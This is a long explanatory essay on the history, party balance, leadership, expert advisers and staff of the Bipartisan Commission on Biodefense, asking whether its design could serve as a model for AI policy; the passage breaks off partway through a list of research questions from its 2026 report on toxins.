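# The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense: how its design builds cross-party credibility, and whether AI policy could copy it

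## What the commission is and how it began

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded American policy body in which former senior officials of both major parties study the country's defenses against biological threats, publish recommendations and press the government to adopt them. It began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense and took its present name in 2019. It has no legal authority. Its members include former senators, governors, members of Congress and cabinet secretaries, and a staff of about four does the daily work. Its current host, a think tank called the Atlantic Council, describes it as the only body of its kind. The commission has lasted twelve years, long enough to make it a possible model for addressing other technical dangers that both parties need to take seriously, including artificial intelligence.

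Biodefense means the policies and programs that protect a country against biological attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks large enough to threaten national security. In the preface to *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense limited itself to events that could cause catastrophic loss of life, disrupt society and destroy confidence in the government. For events of that scale, biodefense covers prevention, deterrence, detection, response, recovery and attribution, which means finding out who was behind an attack.

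No single agency or congressional committee is in charge of a subject this broad. In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense counted 15 federal departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution with biodefense duties. Congress also divides the work. When the commission listed hearings for Congress to hold, it assigned the single topic of a national biodefense strategy to six House committees and five Senate committees. Anyone who wants to change biodefense policy therefore has to persuade many people, some of whom will always belong to the other party.

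### Statutory and private commissions

In American government, "commission" usually suggests a statutory commission, which Congress creates by law. The law sets the mandate, decides who appoints the members and usually fixes an end date. The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, known as the WMD Commission, followed this pattern. Congress created it on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. Two former senators, the Democrat Bob Graham and the Republican Jim Talent, led the nine-member commission. It had 180 days for its assessment and reported in December 2008. Congress then extended the commission so that it could push for its recommendations.

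A private commission can be set up without a law. Its founders choose the subject and the members, donors pay for it, and it can continue for as long as the founders and donors are willing. But it cannot compel anyone to testify or require an agency to share its files. The members of the 2014 panel listed their lack of access to classified and other documents among the limits of their study, and they did not have the money for site visits.

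"We provided this charge to ourselves," the panel's members wrote in the 2015 preface, adding that neither Congress nor the President had commissioned the work. This left them free to narrow their own mandate, which members of a statutory commission could hardly have done. They had set out to assess chemical threats as well as biological ones, but soon dropped the chemical half because they decided that biological threats put more lives at immediate risk.

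### The founding in 2014

Robert Kadlec, a physician and retired Air Force colonel, came up with the idea for the panel and became its founding staff director. The members credit him in their acknowledgments with seeing that such a panel could supply the push that existing efforts lacked.

According to the career summary he gave Congress (Kadlec, 2022), Kadlec had been a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq and had co-written Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, the main biodefense directive of George W. Bush's presidency. He had also run the staff of a Senate subcommittee on bioterrorism, where he drafted the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, and had then advised Bush on biodefense at the White House. In January 2015, weeks after the panel's first meeting, he joined the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Ellen Carlin, a veterinarian, and Asha George,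 who holds a doctorate in public health, co-directed the panel's staff through the first report.

The panel took shape while Ebola was spreading in West Africa and after it had reached the United States. The outbreak exposed the kind of confusion that Kadlec and his colleagues worried about. The 2006 act had made an assistant secretary in the health department responsible for coordinating agencies' response to biological events, but President Obama passed over that official and appointed a separate coordinator, whom the press called the Ebola czar. There was no quick bedside test for the disease, so screeners often relied on thermometers and a list of questions. That same year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had serious safety failures, and decades-old smallpox vials were found in a government freezer in Maryland.

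Ebola gave the panel urgency, but its members had an older grievance. In its mission statement, *Biodefense in Need of Thorough Examination*, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense pointed out that ten years after the 9/11 Commission's report nobody had comprehensively assessed the government's scattered biodefense programs. Four official commissions had raised the biological threat by then:

- the Hart-Rudman commission on national security, in reports from 1999 to 2001;
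- the 9/11 Commission, in 2004;
- the Robb-Silberman commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, in 2005;
- the WMD Commission, in 2008.

The panel's members acknowledged that Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama had all adopted biodefense policies, and that most of the resulting programs had support from both parties in Congress. But they complained that nobody had coordinated the programs. As an example, they cited the White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, a Senate-confirmed post that Congress created in 2007 in a law carrying out the 9/11 Commission's advice. Bush never filled the post. Obama filled it in 2009 without seeking Senate confirmation, and his appointee concentrated on nuclear weapons. By October 2015 it was empty again.

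The panel first met on December 4, 2014, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Its co-chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator who had ended his career as an independent, and Tom Ridge, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania and the first secretary of homeland security. The first witnesses included Talent and the WMD Commission's former executive director, so the panel heard directly from its last official predecessor. It held three more day-long meetings by April 2015. The four meetings took their themes from the four pillars of the presidential directive that Kadlec had helped write: threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery.

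At that stage the panel looked like a temporary project. The Hudson Institute (2014) announced that the panel's work would culminate in a study in spring 2015. The study appeared on October 28, 2015, about half a year late. In its preface, the members promised to keep monitoring what the government did.

### The 2015 and 2024 Blueprints

The 2015 *Blueprint* contains 33 recommendations and 87 action items, which are specific steps for carrying out the recommendations, each assigned to a named official or to Congress. For example, the panel told the secretary of homeland security to replace the BioWatch detectors within five years or take them out of service. BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the government began installing in American cities in 2003, and it can take up to 36 hours to signal a possible pathogen. The panel sorted the action items by whether they should take up to one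 year, one to three years, or three to five years.

The panel's central finding was that biodefense had no single leader, comprehensive strategy or unified budget. Its main recommendation was to put the Vice President in charge, with authority to review every agency's biodefense budget. It rejected the alternatives because a department cannot give orders to other departments, a czar usually lacks lasting authority, and White House staff offices disappear when administrations change. Two of the members had seen this last problem themselves. Donna Shalala, as Clinton's health secretary, sent the first official to handle biodefense policy at the White House in 1998, but the position vanished after the 2000 election. Ridge created a biodefense directorate there in 2002, and Obama abolished it. The members wrote that they shared responsibility for the country's shortcomings in biodefense, and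 these two episodes make that admission easier to believe.

The commission replaced this document in May 2024 with a new *Blueprint*, its fourteenth report, containing 36 recommendations and 185 action items. It dedicated the report to Lieberman, who had died that March. The commission also changed its mind about who should lead, giving the job to the National Security Advisor, with a new deputy for the daily work, and asking Congress to write the advisor's role into law. The 2024 edition has separate recommendations on indoor air, schools, and the risks where artificial intelligence meets the life sciences, which the 2015 edition did not. The commission also repeated its call to replace BioWatch, which it now described as "a waste of money."

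Axios's *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024) highlighted the commission's warning about a cycle of "panic and neglect," in which money and attention increase during a crisis and fall away afterward. The commissioners went further in their preface, writing that COVID-19 would not have taken such a deadly toll if the country had promptly carried out the 33 recommendations of 2015. Nobody can test that claim, and the commission has an obvious interest in making it.

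The commission's list of action items grew from 87 to 185, partly because it covers new subjects and goes into finer detail. But a list that long, spread over most of the federal government, will overlap with things that agencies and Congress meant to do anyway, so the number of items adopted is by itself weak evidence of the commission's influence.

### From study panel to standing commission

On September 17, 2019, four years after its first report, the panel renamed itself. In the announcement, *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense is now the Bipartisan Commission* (2019), George, by then its executive director, said, "We do not simply study the problem." She spoke of a "self-imposed mandate" and compared the body's urgency with that of congressional commissions. The private group kept its leadership and gained no new powers, but its new title was one that most people in Washington associate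 with an act of Congress.

Both of the commission's *Blueprints* open with an imaginary congressional inquiry after a biological attack on the Fourth of July. In the 2015 version, the fictional chairman regrets that the nation failed to heed the 9/11 Commission and the WMD Commission. In the 2024 version, the commission added itself to his list.

By 2019 the project had become a standing body that continued after its first report to pursue and update its recommendations. After a public meeting on artificial intelligence in June 2026, it published *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for ending pandemics.

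### The layers of the design

Commissioners are the full members of the commission, usually former elected officials or political appointees, and the commission publishes its reports in their names. Two of them, one associated with each party, serve as co-chairs. The commission separately lists ex officio members, who are expert advisers. They are not ex officio in the usual sense of sitting on a body because they hold a particular office. A small professional staff works under both groups.

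The host institution is the think tank or institute that lends the commission its name, premises or administrative support. The commission has also used a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal identity of its own. The Hudson Institute was its fiscal sponsor for years.

The table compares the lineups in the 2015 *Blueprint* and *Promote the Antidote*, the commission's May 2026 report on toxins.

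| Layer | October 2015 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Joe Lieberman, Tom Ridge | Tom Ridge, Donna Shalala |
| Other commissioners | 4 | 8 |
| Ex officio members | 7 | 3 |
| Staff | 4, including an intern | 4 |
| Host | Hudson Institute; Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies at the Potomac Institute | Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security at the Atlantic Council |

The political layer has grown from six commissioners to ten, while the expert layer has shrunk from seven ex officio members to three. One of the new commissioners, the physician Rajesh Panjabi, moved up from the ex officio list in February 2026. All six original commissioners except Lieberman are on the 2026 list, the three remaining ex officio members all joined in 2015, and George still directs the staff.

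The commission has no power to compel anyone, so it depends largely on cross-party credibility, meaning the willingness of officials in both parties to hear, cite and act on its advice. The source of that credibility is less clear. It might come from the commission's well-known leaders, who can get a meeting with almost anyone in Congress. The experts and staff may matter more, because they supply proposals that have to survive scrutiny once the meeting begins. The host's reputation could help or hurt. Much of the credibility may also come from the subject, because biodefense programs had supporters in both parties before the commission existed. If so, the same design would work less well in a more divided field.

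Credibility that belongs to particular people will fade as they retire or die, however well the organization is designed. The commission has already lost one founding chair and changed hosts, so there is some evidence about whether its credibility lasts.

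## Two chairs and members from both parties

The commission has two chairs so that each party hears about the commission's work from someone it already knows. A Republican senator who receives a report recommending new powers for the White House has good reason to wonder whether it is a Democratic project, and a Democrat would be just as wary of a report from Republicans. Neither has time to check 33 recommendations for partisan motives. If a respected figure from their own party has signed the report, they can skip that check and ask whether the proposals would work.

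A signature lends a report credibility because the signer puts his reputation at risk. Ridge's standing among Republicans would have suffered if the 2015 report had turned out to be a list of Democratic priorities, and Lieberman ran a similar risk with Democrats. Each had a reason to remove anything he could not defend to his own party. That probably made the recommendations easier to accept, though it may also have made them more cautious.

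### Lieberman and Ridge in autumn 2015

The chairs began publishing together before the report was finished. In June 2015 Ridge and Lieberman argued in *America Needs to Strengthen Biodefense Now* that whoever led biodefense needed authority over budgets. "Nobody wants another ineffectual czar," they wrote in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. They published another joint article in the Philadelphia Inquirer on October 28, the day the report came out. In a summary of its early impact, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2016) also listed two television interviews that day, Ridge's with Fox News and Lieberman's with Newsmax. Both channels have mostly conservative audiences, so the chairs were evidently not splitting media outlets between them by party.

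That afternoon they testified before the Senate's homeland security committee. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and Obama was president, so the panel needed Republican committee chairmen to hold hearings and move bills, and a Democratic White House to reorganize the executive branch.

The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Assessing the State of Our Nation's Biodefense* (2016), shows old friendships between the chairs and the committee. Lieberman had once chaired the committee, and its Republican chairman, Ron Johnson, welcomed him and Ridge as "two great Americans." The senior Democrat, Tom Carper, had entered the House in the same class as Ridge and had managed Lieberman's presidential primary campaign in Delaware. In his prepared remarks, *Statement of Ranking Member Tom Carper*, he wrote, "Here they are side by side!" Carper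 had known Ridge for more than thirty years, so he probably didn't need a Democrat to vouch for him.

The two witnesses split the questions by experience. When Johnson asked how a unified biodefense budget would work, Lieberman admitted that the panel "did not dig down on that." He gave what he called a legislator's response, then deferred to Ridge as the former cabinet member. Ridge said the Vice President could compare each department's request with a national strategy and shift money where they did not match. He recalled that Dick Cheney, as Vice President, had helped create a nuclear detection office and had promoted biodefense programs in Congress. Cheney was a useful example to give Republicans, because Joe Biden would have been the first Vice President to do the job under the plan.

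Ridge said that the panel was looking for "bipartisan champions," and it found two, Johnson and Carper, for at least one task: taking its main recommendation to Biden, the one person it depended on. Lieberman had so far only notified Biden's chief of staff and sent over a copy of the report. Carper said he would try to reach Biden that week and asked the witnesses to help him rehearse the conversation. According to the panel's own summary, Biden met with both chairs and with Johnson and Carper on December 16, seven weeks after the panel published the recommendation. Staff from his office and the National Security Council met with the panel's staff in January. These meetings did not lead to a lasting change, since the commission was still asking for a single leader in 2024.

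This committee was an easy audience, however. Lieberman recalled that its members had cooperated across party lines when much of Congress did not, and its Republicans and Democrats sat mixed together. Some senators also had local reasons to care. Avian flu had killed or forced the culling of about 48 million birds, two-thirds of them in Iowa according to Joni Ernst, the state's Republican senator, and Carper represented a chicken-producing state. These senators would probably have been interested in biodefense regardless of who signed the report.

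The chairs had a harder time in the House six days later. They submitted a single written statement for the whole panel, which the House Committee on Homeland Security printed in *Defending Against Bioterrorism* (2016). The committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, praised them for working well together "in a bipartisan way." But he had been advocating the return of a special assistant to the president for biodefense, and he wanted to hear why the Vice President would do better. The senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, also had "some questions about the particular structure." The pairing of the chairs had not persuaded either man in advance, but it may have kept the argument practical, since neither treated the plan as the other party's idea.

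The panel sometimes used the same method without its chairs. In February 2016 it sent Shalala, a Democrat, and James Greenwood, a former Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, to testify before the oversight subcommittee of House Energy and Commerce, the committee responsible for much of public health. Greenwood had once chaired that subcommittee (George, 2023), so he, like Lieberman in the Senate, was testifying before a body he had led. But the panel did not always send one witness from each party. Earlier that month, Kenneth Wainstein, a former homeland security adviser to George W. Bush, testified with an ex officio member, Gerald Parker.

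### Counting the parties

Any party count depends on how one classifies people who changed parties or never ran for office. The count below assigns former elected officials to the party they represented for most of their time in office, and everyone else to the party of the president who first appointed them to a senior political post.

The rule used here counts Lieberman as a Democrat, but he is the hardest of the elected members to classify by party. He won three Senate elections as a Democrat and was the party's vice-presidential candidate in 2000. In 2006 he lost the Democratic primary and kept his seat as an independent, and in 2008 he endorsed the Republican John McCain for president. *Bipartisan Panel States Nation in Need of Centralized Leadership and Major Reform* (2015), the launch announcement of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, labeled him "I-CT," for independent from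 Connecticut, and Ridge "R-PA."

Wainstein never held elected office. His official biography, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Honorable Ken Wainstein*, describes his long career as a prosecutor and Justice Department official but doesn't give his party. George W. Bush made him United States Attorney in Washington and later homeland security adviser, so this report counts him as a Republican. He also served in Biden's Department of Homeland Security from 2022 to 2025.

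| Date | Republican side | Democratic side | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Ridge, Greenwood, Wainstein | Lieberman, Shalala, Daschle | 3–3 |
| February 2021 | Ridge, Greenwood, Wainstein | Lieberman, Shalala, Daschle, Monaco | 3–4 |
| February 2023 | Ridge, Greenwood, Brooks, Upton | Lieberman, Shalala, Daschle, Hamburg | 4–4 |
| March 2025 | Ridge, Greenwood, Brooks, Upton, Wainstein | Shalala, Daschle, Hamburg | 5–3 |
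| September 2025 | Ridge, Greenwood, Brooks, Upton, Wainstein | Shalala, Daschle, Hamburg, Eshoo | 5–4 |
| February 2026 | Ridge, Greenwood, Brooks, Upton, Wainstein | Shalala, Daschle, Hamburg, Eshoo, Panjabi | 5–5 |

Tom Daschle was the Democratic leader in the Senate when someone mailed anthrax to his office in 2001. Lisa Monaco advised Obama on homeland security. Margaret Hamburg ran the Food and Drug Administration under Obama, and Rajesh Panjabi directed global health security and biodefense in Biden's White House. Republicans Susan Brooks of Indiana and Fred Upton of Michigan served in the House, as did Democrat Anna Eshoo of California.

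The 2021 row comes from the list that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021) gave when Shalala returned from her term in Congress. The September 2025 row comes from the commission's mission page, and the March 2025 row is the same list without Eshoo, who had not yet joined.

The commission has been split almost evenly between the parties for most of its history. The gap was widest in 2025, when Wainstein returned while Lieberman's place among the Democrats was still empty. The commission then added two people from the Democratic side, and the numbers became equal again when Panjabi moved up from ex officio member, a change the Atlantic Council (2026) announced on February 4.

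Classifying members differently would change these counts slightly. If Lieberman counts as an independent, the 2015 panel had three Republicans, two Democrats and one independent. If Wainstein counts by his most recent appointment instead of his first, the Democratic side led 5–4 in September 2025 and 6–4 in February 2026. The commission seems happy with the ambiguity. When Wainstein came back, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) quoted Shalala as saying that he "embodies" the word "bipartisan" in its name.

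Several appointments seem intended to balance the parties. Brooks and Hamburg joined in December 2021, and their joint announcement, which HSToday carried, identified one as a Republican and the other as a Democrat. Ridge said the two new members were a reminder that the word "bipartisan" was "not just an afterthought." When Wainstein left for Biden's administration, the commission filled the vacancy with Upton, whom the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2023) introduced as a Republican.

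The commission does not appear to have published a charter, a rule on party balance, terms of office or a procedure for dissent. Neither its mission page nor its current program page, *About the commission*, lists how many members belong to each party. By contrast, the law that created the 9/11 Commission allowed no more than five of its ten members to come from the same party.

No public rule would stop the commission from letting a gap like the one in 2025 persist or grow. Outsiders also cannot tell how hard the members had to bargain. Lieberman gave some indication when he told the Senate that the panel had "backed into" recommending the Vice President, and that everyone had opposed creating a new White House adviser or another czar. A published vote or a dissenting statement would let readers judge whether unanimity on the other recommendations came from real agreement, trading, or members'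 lack of interest in the details.

### Replacing Lieberman

Lieberman died suddenly on March 27, 2024, six weeks before the commission was due to release its new *Blueprint*. On April 25 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2024) named Shalala co-chair, effective immediately. "I am sure that Joe would have given this decision his imprimatur," Ridge said in the announcement. The commission did not explain how it chose her.

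Shalala was a safe successor because she had belonged to the panel from the start, apart from her term in the House, and had led the work on its 2018 report about state and local governments. Her party affiliation is also clearer than Lieberman's. She was Bill Clinton's health secretary for eight years and later a Democratic congresswoman from Florida. Between them, she and Ridge have led two departments central to biodefense, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security.

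The commission did lose some connections when Shalala replaced Lieberman. He had spent 24 years in the Senate and had chaired the committee that later held the first hearing on the 2015 report, while she had served a single term in the House. She also could not replace his unusual political position. He had been the Democratic candidate for Vice President and had later endorsed a Republican for president, so he could approach senators of either party without being seen as an opponent.

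The pairing of chairs from both parties has survived, and the Atlantic Council billed Ridge and Shalala together for *Pandora's prompt*, a June 2026 event on AI and biological threats. So far, the commission has replaced one founding member with another as chair. Both chairs are in their eighties, so it will probably have to choose someone who was not there at the beginning. Half of the ten current commissioners joined after the first report, which gives it a reasonable choice of candidates from both parties.

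### From allies in Congress to commissioners

Three of those later recruits had used the panel's work while they were still in the House. In its 2016 impact summary, the panel listed the following contacts:

- On January 12, Brooks and Eshoo cited its work in a letter asking colleagues to support a bill on public health emergencies.
- On February 3, Brooks met Wainstein to discuss oversight and possible legislation.
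- On March 10, Upton cited the panel in a newspaper article about the Zika virus. He chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the time.

Brooks and Eshoo began leading a House caucus on biodefense together in 2018. Lieberman later credited Brooks with getting many of the 2015 recommendations into the law that renewed the country's main pandemic preparedness programs. Brooks left Congress in January 2021 and joined the commission that December. Upton joined in February 2023, about a month after leaving office. Eshoo retired in January 2025 and joined that September.

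When Eshoo joined, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) noted that she had already worked with Upton on the 21st Century Cures Act, a large medical research law passed in 2016, and with Brooks on the 2019 renewal of the preparedness law. All three, like Greenwood, had served on the Energy and Commerce Committee, so the commission has four members who know how that committee works and whom to call there.

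This is a sensible way to recruit because a legislator who has already cited the commission's work knows what she is joining, and she can tell former colleagues that she found the work useful before she had any tie to the commission. It also lets the commission keep using the biodefense knowledge of people who might otherwise move to other work when they leave office.

It is weaker evidence that the commission changes minds. Eshoo supported the original preparedness law in 2006, eight years before the panel existed, and one of her priorities in it was creating a federal agency to develop vaccines and drugs against biological threats. Upton and Brooks had their own records on the subject. The panel seems to have found politicians who already cared about biodefense and given them material to use, which is valuable but a smaller achievement than winning over skeptics. The process also selects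 for agreement. If sympathetic legislators become commissioners and hostile ones do not, the commission may end up talking mostly to people who already agree with it.

### Evidence from experiments

Bolsen, Druckman and Cook tested some of the psychology behind this design in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), using a survey experiment on public support for an energy law. They gave people different information about which politicians backed the law. People usually judged it partly by whether their own party supported it. They relied less on party when they learned that some politicians from each side were in favor, but learning that both parties were united behind the law did not have the same effect. The commission resembles the case where some politicians from each side agree, because its members come from both parties but cannot commit either party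 to a position.

A later experiment came closer to the commission's subject. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022), Flores and colleagues asked 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States, about pandemic policies, attributing the same policies to different sources. People on the left and right preferred a policy when it came from their own side's politicians. Policies from bipartisan coalitions or nonpartisan experts won broader support.

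This is encouraging for the commission, but it also suggests that its experts might earn some of the same trust without the politicians. Both experiments also surveyed ordinary people. A member of Congress has a staff, a voting record, donors and party leaders to think about, and knows far more about who is behind a proposal. The experiments did not measure how many votes Ridge's signature would win in Congress.

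### Which Republicans?

A commission with five Republicans can still fail to reach the people who now run the Republican Party. Most of the commission's Republicans made their careers before Donald Trump took over the party. Ridge and Wainstein held their best-known posts under Bush, who also gave Brooks her first major federal post, as a United States attorney in Indiana. Greenwood left the House in 2005. Upton served there until 2023, but he started out in Ronald Reagan's budget office, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressman Fred Upton*.

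The problem is more serious because four of the five Republican commissioners have publicly opposed Trump, and many in his party treat support for him as a test of loyalty. Ridge and Greenwood endorsed Biden in 2020, and Wainstein joined a group of former Republican national security officials who did the same. Upton was one of ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. Brooks, the fifth commissioner, voted against impeachment in 2019 and left Congress ten days before the second vote.

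An endorsement from these four may give little protection to a Republican official who depends on Trump's goodwill, and could even be a liability. If so, the commission's five-five split makes its reach look wider than it is. The Democratic side has less of this problem because Obama's and Biden's former appointees are still in their party's mainstream, although the commission has nobody from the party's left wing either.

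The usual argument for using former officials is that they can speak freely because they do not face a primary or need a president's help to keep their jobs. Upton used that freedom in April 2026, when he brought the commission to his old university. According to the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support*, he recalled taking congressional staff to meet researchers there and warned about the current administration's proposed cuts to research funding, a warning that a sitting Republican might well not have given.

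But the people who are freest to criticize an administration are often those whose party has stopped listening to them. By speaking candidly, they can inform the public and tell Congress what agencies would rather not admit, though they are much less likely to persuade a White House that regards them as opponents.

Some evidence suggests that the commission's ideas can still become policy. Trump's first administration issued a national biodefense strategy in 2018, three years after the commission recommended one, and the commission says that his second took up some of its proposals in the 2025 AI plan. Officials may have adopted these ideas on their merits or reached them independently, but either way they did not reject them because of the commissioners' politics.

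The commission could do more to close the gap by recruiting a Republican who served under Trump. One possibility is Kadlec, who founded the panel and ran preparedness and response at the health department in Trump's first term. Until someone with that background joins, the commission's Republicans will mainly represent the party as it was when Ridge and Upton started their careers.

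## Ex officio experts, staff and the making of a report

The former politicians on the commission help its reports get read, but they seem to do little of the writing. Most of the knowledge in them comes from expert advisers, outside witnesses and the staff.

This division of labor was easy to see on February 3, 2016, when Wainstein testified before a House subcommittee on emerging military threats alongside Gerald Parker, a veterinarian, scientist and ex officio member. The House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Outside Views on Biodefense for the Department of Defense* (2016), shows that Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, greeted Wainstein as a former White House colleague. She then asked what the government had learned from the rush to develop an Ebola vaccine, and Parker answered. When she invited Wainstein to add something, he declined, saying that Parker had "covered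 it."

The subcommittee questioned the two men in six rounds. Parker spoke in all six, while Wainstein gave full answers in only two, about intelligence on biological weapons and about why the Vice President should be in charge. Parker, who had commanded the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, explained how an Army site at Dugway, Utah, had shipped live anthrax spores to other laboratories even though its workers followed their protocols. He said scientists did not fully understand how to kill the spores and had no standard method for doing it.

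Parker was less comfortable discussing business. When Stefanik asked which incentives would bring drug companies into biodefense, he said he worked in a university and might not be the best person to give details. Duncan Hunter, a California Republican, complained that he had heard a call to "sing Kumbaya" but no actual incentives. Parker then cited Project BioShield as an incentive. Under that program, in 2004, Congress had set aside money in advance, so companies knew someone would buy the drugs and vaccines they developed.

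Wainstein, a former prosecutor, would have struggled with many of these questions alone. Parker could have handled most of them without him, but he might have been received less warmly.

### An unusual use of "ex officio"

"Ex officio" is Latin for "by virtue of office." The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual on running meetings, gives the example of a treasurer who automatically sits on the finance committee. Under those rules, he has the same rights as the other members, including a vote.

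Federal advisory boards often give ex officio members a seat but no vote. For example, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on the safety and security of biological research, has up to 25 voting members, plus non-voting ex officio members from 15 departments and agencies, according to the Department of Health and Human Services page *Boards Committees*. Parker once held one of these non-voting seats because of his Pentagon job. The *Ex Officios Roster* (2012) lists him as Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Chemical and Biological Defense.

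The commission's ex officio members can keep their places when they change jobs, as two of the current three have done since 2015, so "senior adviser" would be a more accurate title. But "ex officio member" sounds more prestigious, and it ranks an expert above the staff without making them a commissioner.

During the 2015 study, these members attended the panel's meetings, and the staff sent them its analysis of each meeting to review. Some also spoke at the meetings as witnesses. Parker represented the panel before Congress, where he explained how it had settled on the Vice President, so he evidently knew its deliberations well.

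Ex officio members do not sign the reports. Only Lieberman and Ridge signed the preface to the 2015 *Blueprint*. The commission's publications do not make clear whether ex officio members may vote, or whether the commissioners ever hold formal votes. An expert could argue against a recommendation in private, but readers would not know about it.

### From seven experts to three

The table shows who the seven original ex officio members were and which of them remained in May 2026.

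| Member in 2015 | Background | Listed in May 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Yonah Alexander | Terrorism scholar; director of the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies, one of the panel's two hosts | No; died in April 2024 |
| William Karesh | Wildlife veterinarian; executive at EcoHealth Alliance | Yes |
| Rachel Levinson | Science policy specialist at Arizona State University | Yes |
| Lewis Libby | Lawyer and former White House official; executive at the Hudson Institute, the other host | Yes |
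| Gerald Parker | Veterinarian and former Army laboratory commander; vice president at Texas A&M's health science center | No; took a White House post in 2025 |
| George Poste | Veterinarian and scientist at Arizona State University | No |
| Tevi Troy | Former deputy health secretary under George W. Bush | No |

The losses are recent. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) lists all seven original ex officio members, and its 2024 *Blueprint* thanks those seven and an eighth, Panjabi, who has since become a commissioner. The Commission does not appear to have explained why Poste and Troy left.

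The commission lost its two advisers with the most experience of defense science, Parker and Poste. The commission's biography of Poste, *George Poste, DVM, PhD, DSC*, describes him as a consultant to the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. None of the three remaining advisers is a physician, a toxicologist or an AI specialist. The commission has partly made up for this by appointing two physicians, Hamburg and Panjabi, as commissioners. None of the original six commissioners was a physician, so the line between politicians and experts is less sharp than it was in 2015.

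Alexander and Libby both worked for the panel's hosts. Involving them was natural because the hosts were providing rooms and administration, but it makes those two seats look partly like a courtesy. The rest of the group was also fairly narrow. Two members came from the same university, and three of the seven were veterinarians, as was Carlin, the staff's co-director. Having so many veterinarians was reasonable because many new diseases come from animals. It may also help explain why the panel devoted a full recommendation to "One Health," the idea that human, animal and environmental health depend on one another. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *William B. Karesh, DVM*, Karesh coined the term in 2003.

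Libby has the most partisan history of the group. He was Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff from 2001 to 2005. In 2007 a federal jury convicted him of perjury, obstruction of justice and making false statements during an investigation into who had exposed CIA officer Valerie Plame. Bush commuted his 30-month prison sentence that year, and Trump pardoned him in 2018. The commission's biography of him, *The Honorable Lewis “Scooter” Libby, JD*, covers his government posts and his decade as a senior vice president at Hudson but omits the conviction and the pardon.

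Libby's experience was relevant in 2015 because he had run a Vice President's office and the panel wanted to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense. But many Democrats associate him with the Plame case and the Iraq war, so he would be a poor choice to present the commission's work to them. Trump's pardon may not help Libby much with Republicans who support Trump either, since Trump said at the time that he didn't know him.

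Karesh's history causes a different problem because he was executive vice president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. EcoHealth passed part of a federal grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses, which put it at the center of the argument over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. In May 2024 the health department suspended EcoHealth's funding over its handling of the grant, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. The department did not bar Karesh. He still held his post in March 2024, according to the podcast interview *William Karesh, DVM* (Pastor, 2024), and The Org's directory entry *William Karesh* dates his departure to that August.

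Karesh's commission biography also omits EcoHealth, which is a mistake because anyone who searches for his name will find the connection. In February 2023, while Karesh was still working there, George told a House subcommittee what the commission's work could contribute to investigations of how pandemics begin. Subcommittee members could fairly have asked whether someone at EcoHealth had advised the commission on that subject. Listing EcoHealth in the biography and stating when Karesh recuses himself would help answer such questions.

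Levinson's background is less controversial. She worked in the White House science office before moving to Arizona State, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Rachel Levinson, MA*. In January 2025, the health department named her to succeed Parker as chair of the federal biosecurity board, where he had once held an ex officio seat (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025).

### A staff of four

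In 2015 the two co-directors, Carlin and George, had an intern and an assistant, Patricia de la Sota. By March 2021 George was the sole director, and de la Sota had become operations manager. The other two employees were Robert Bradley, a policy associate, and John O'Brien, a research associate. Carlin had left the staff but still helped develop the findings of that year's report. In May 2026 Bradley and O'Brien were both associate directors, and Wendy Villalta was assistant director.

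The staff has not grown since 2015, although the commission and its list of action items have. But the staff is more experienced. Three of the four people on the 2026 staff list have worked for the commission for at least five years.

George's earlier career probably shaped the commission's style. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr Asha M George, DrPH* describes her as a former senior staffer and subcommittee staff director for the House homeland security committee. People in those jobs organize hearings, question agencies and help draft bills. The commission's recommendations and lists of proposed hearings often read as if they were written for such staff.

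The commission also relies heavily on George, who directs its research and testifies for it. It survived Kadlec's early departure because two other people could take over. Bradley and O'Brien might now be able to take over if George left, but neither has her public profile.

### The 2026 report on toxins

*Promote the Antidote*, the commission's report on toxins, shows how this small group turns a subject into recommendations for the government. Toxins are poisons made by living things, such as ricin from castor beans or botulinum toxin from bacteria. They can be deadly in tiny amounts but do not spread from person to person. The commission argued that policymakers had neglected toxins because they were focused on contagious viruses and bacteria.

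The commission began with eight research questions:

- What toxin threats has the country faced in the past, and what does it face now?
- Why would an attacker choose a toxin over a contagious agent?
- Which toxins have people used in attacks and crimes?
- How do toxins affect human health and the environment?
- Which diagnostic tools and treatments exist?
- How can the country clean up contaminated areas?
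- Is the military ready to fight against toxin weapons?
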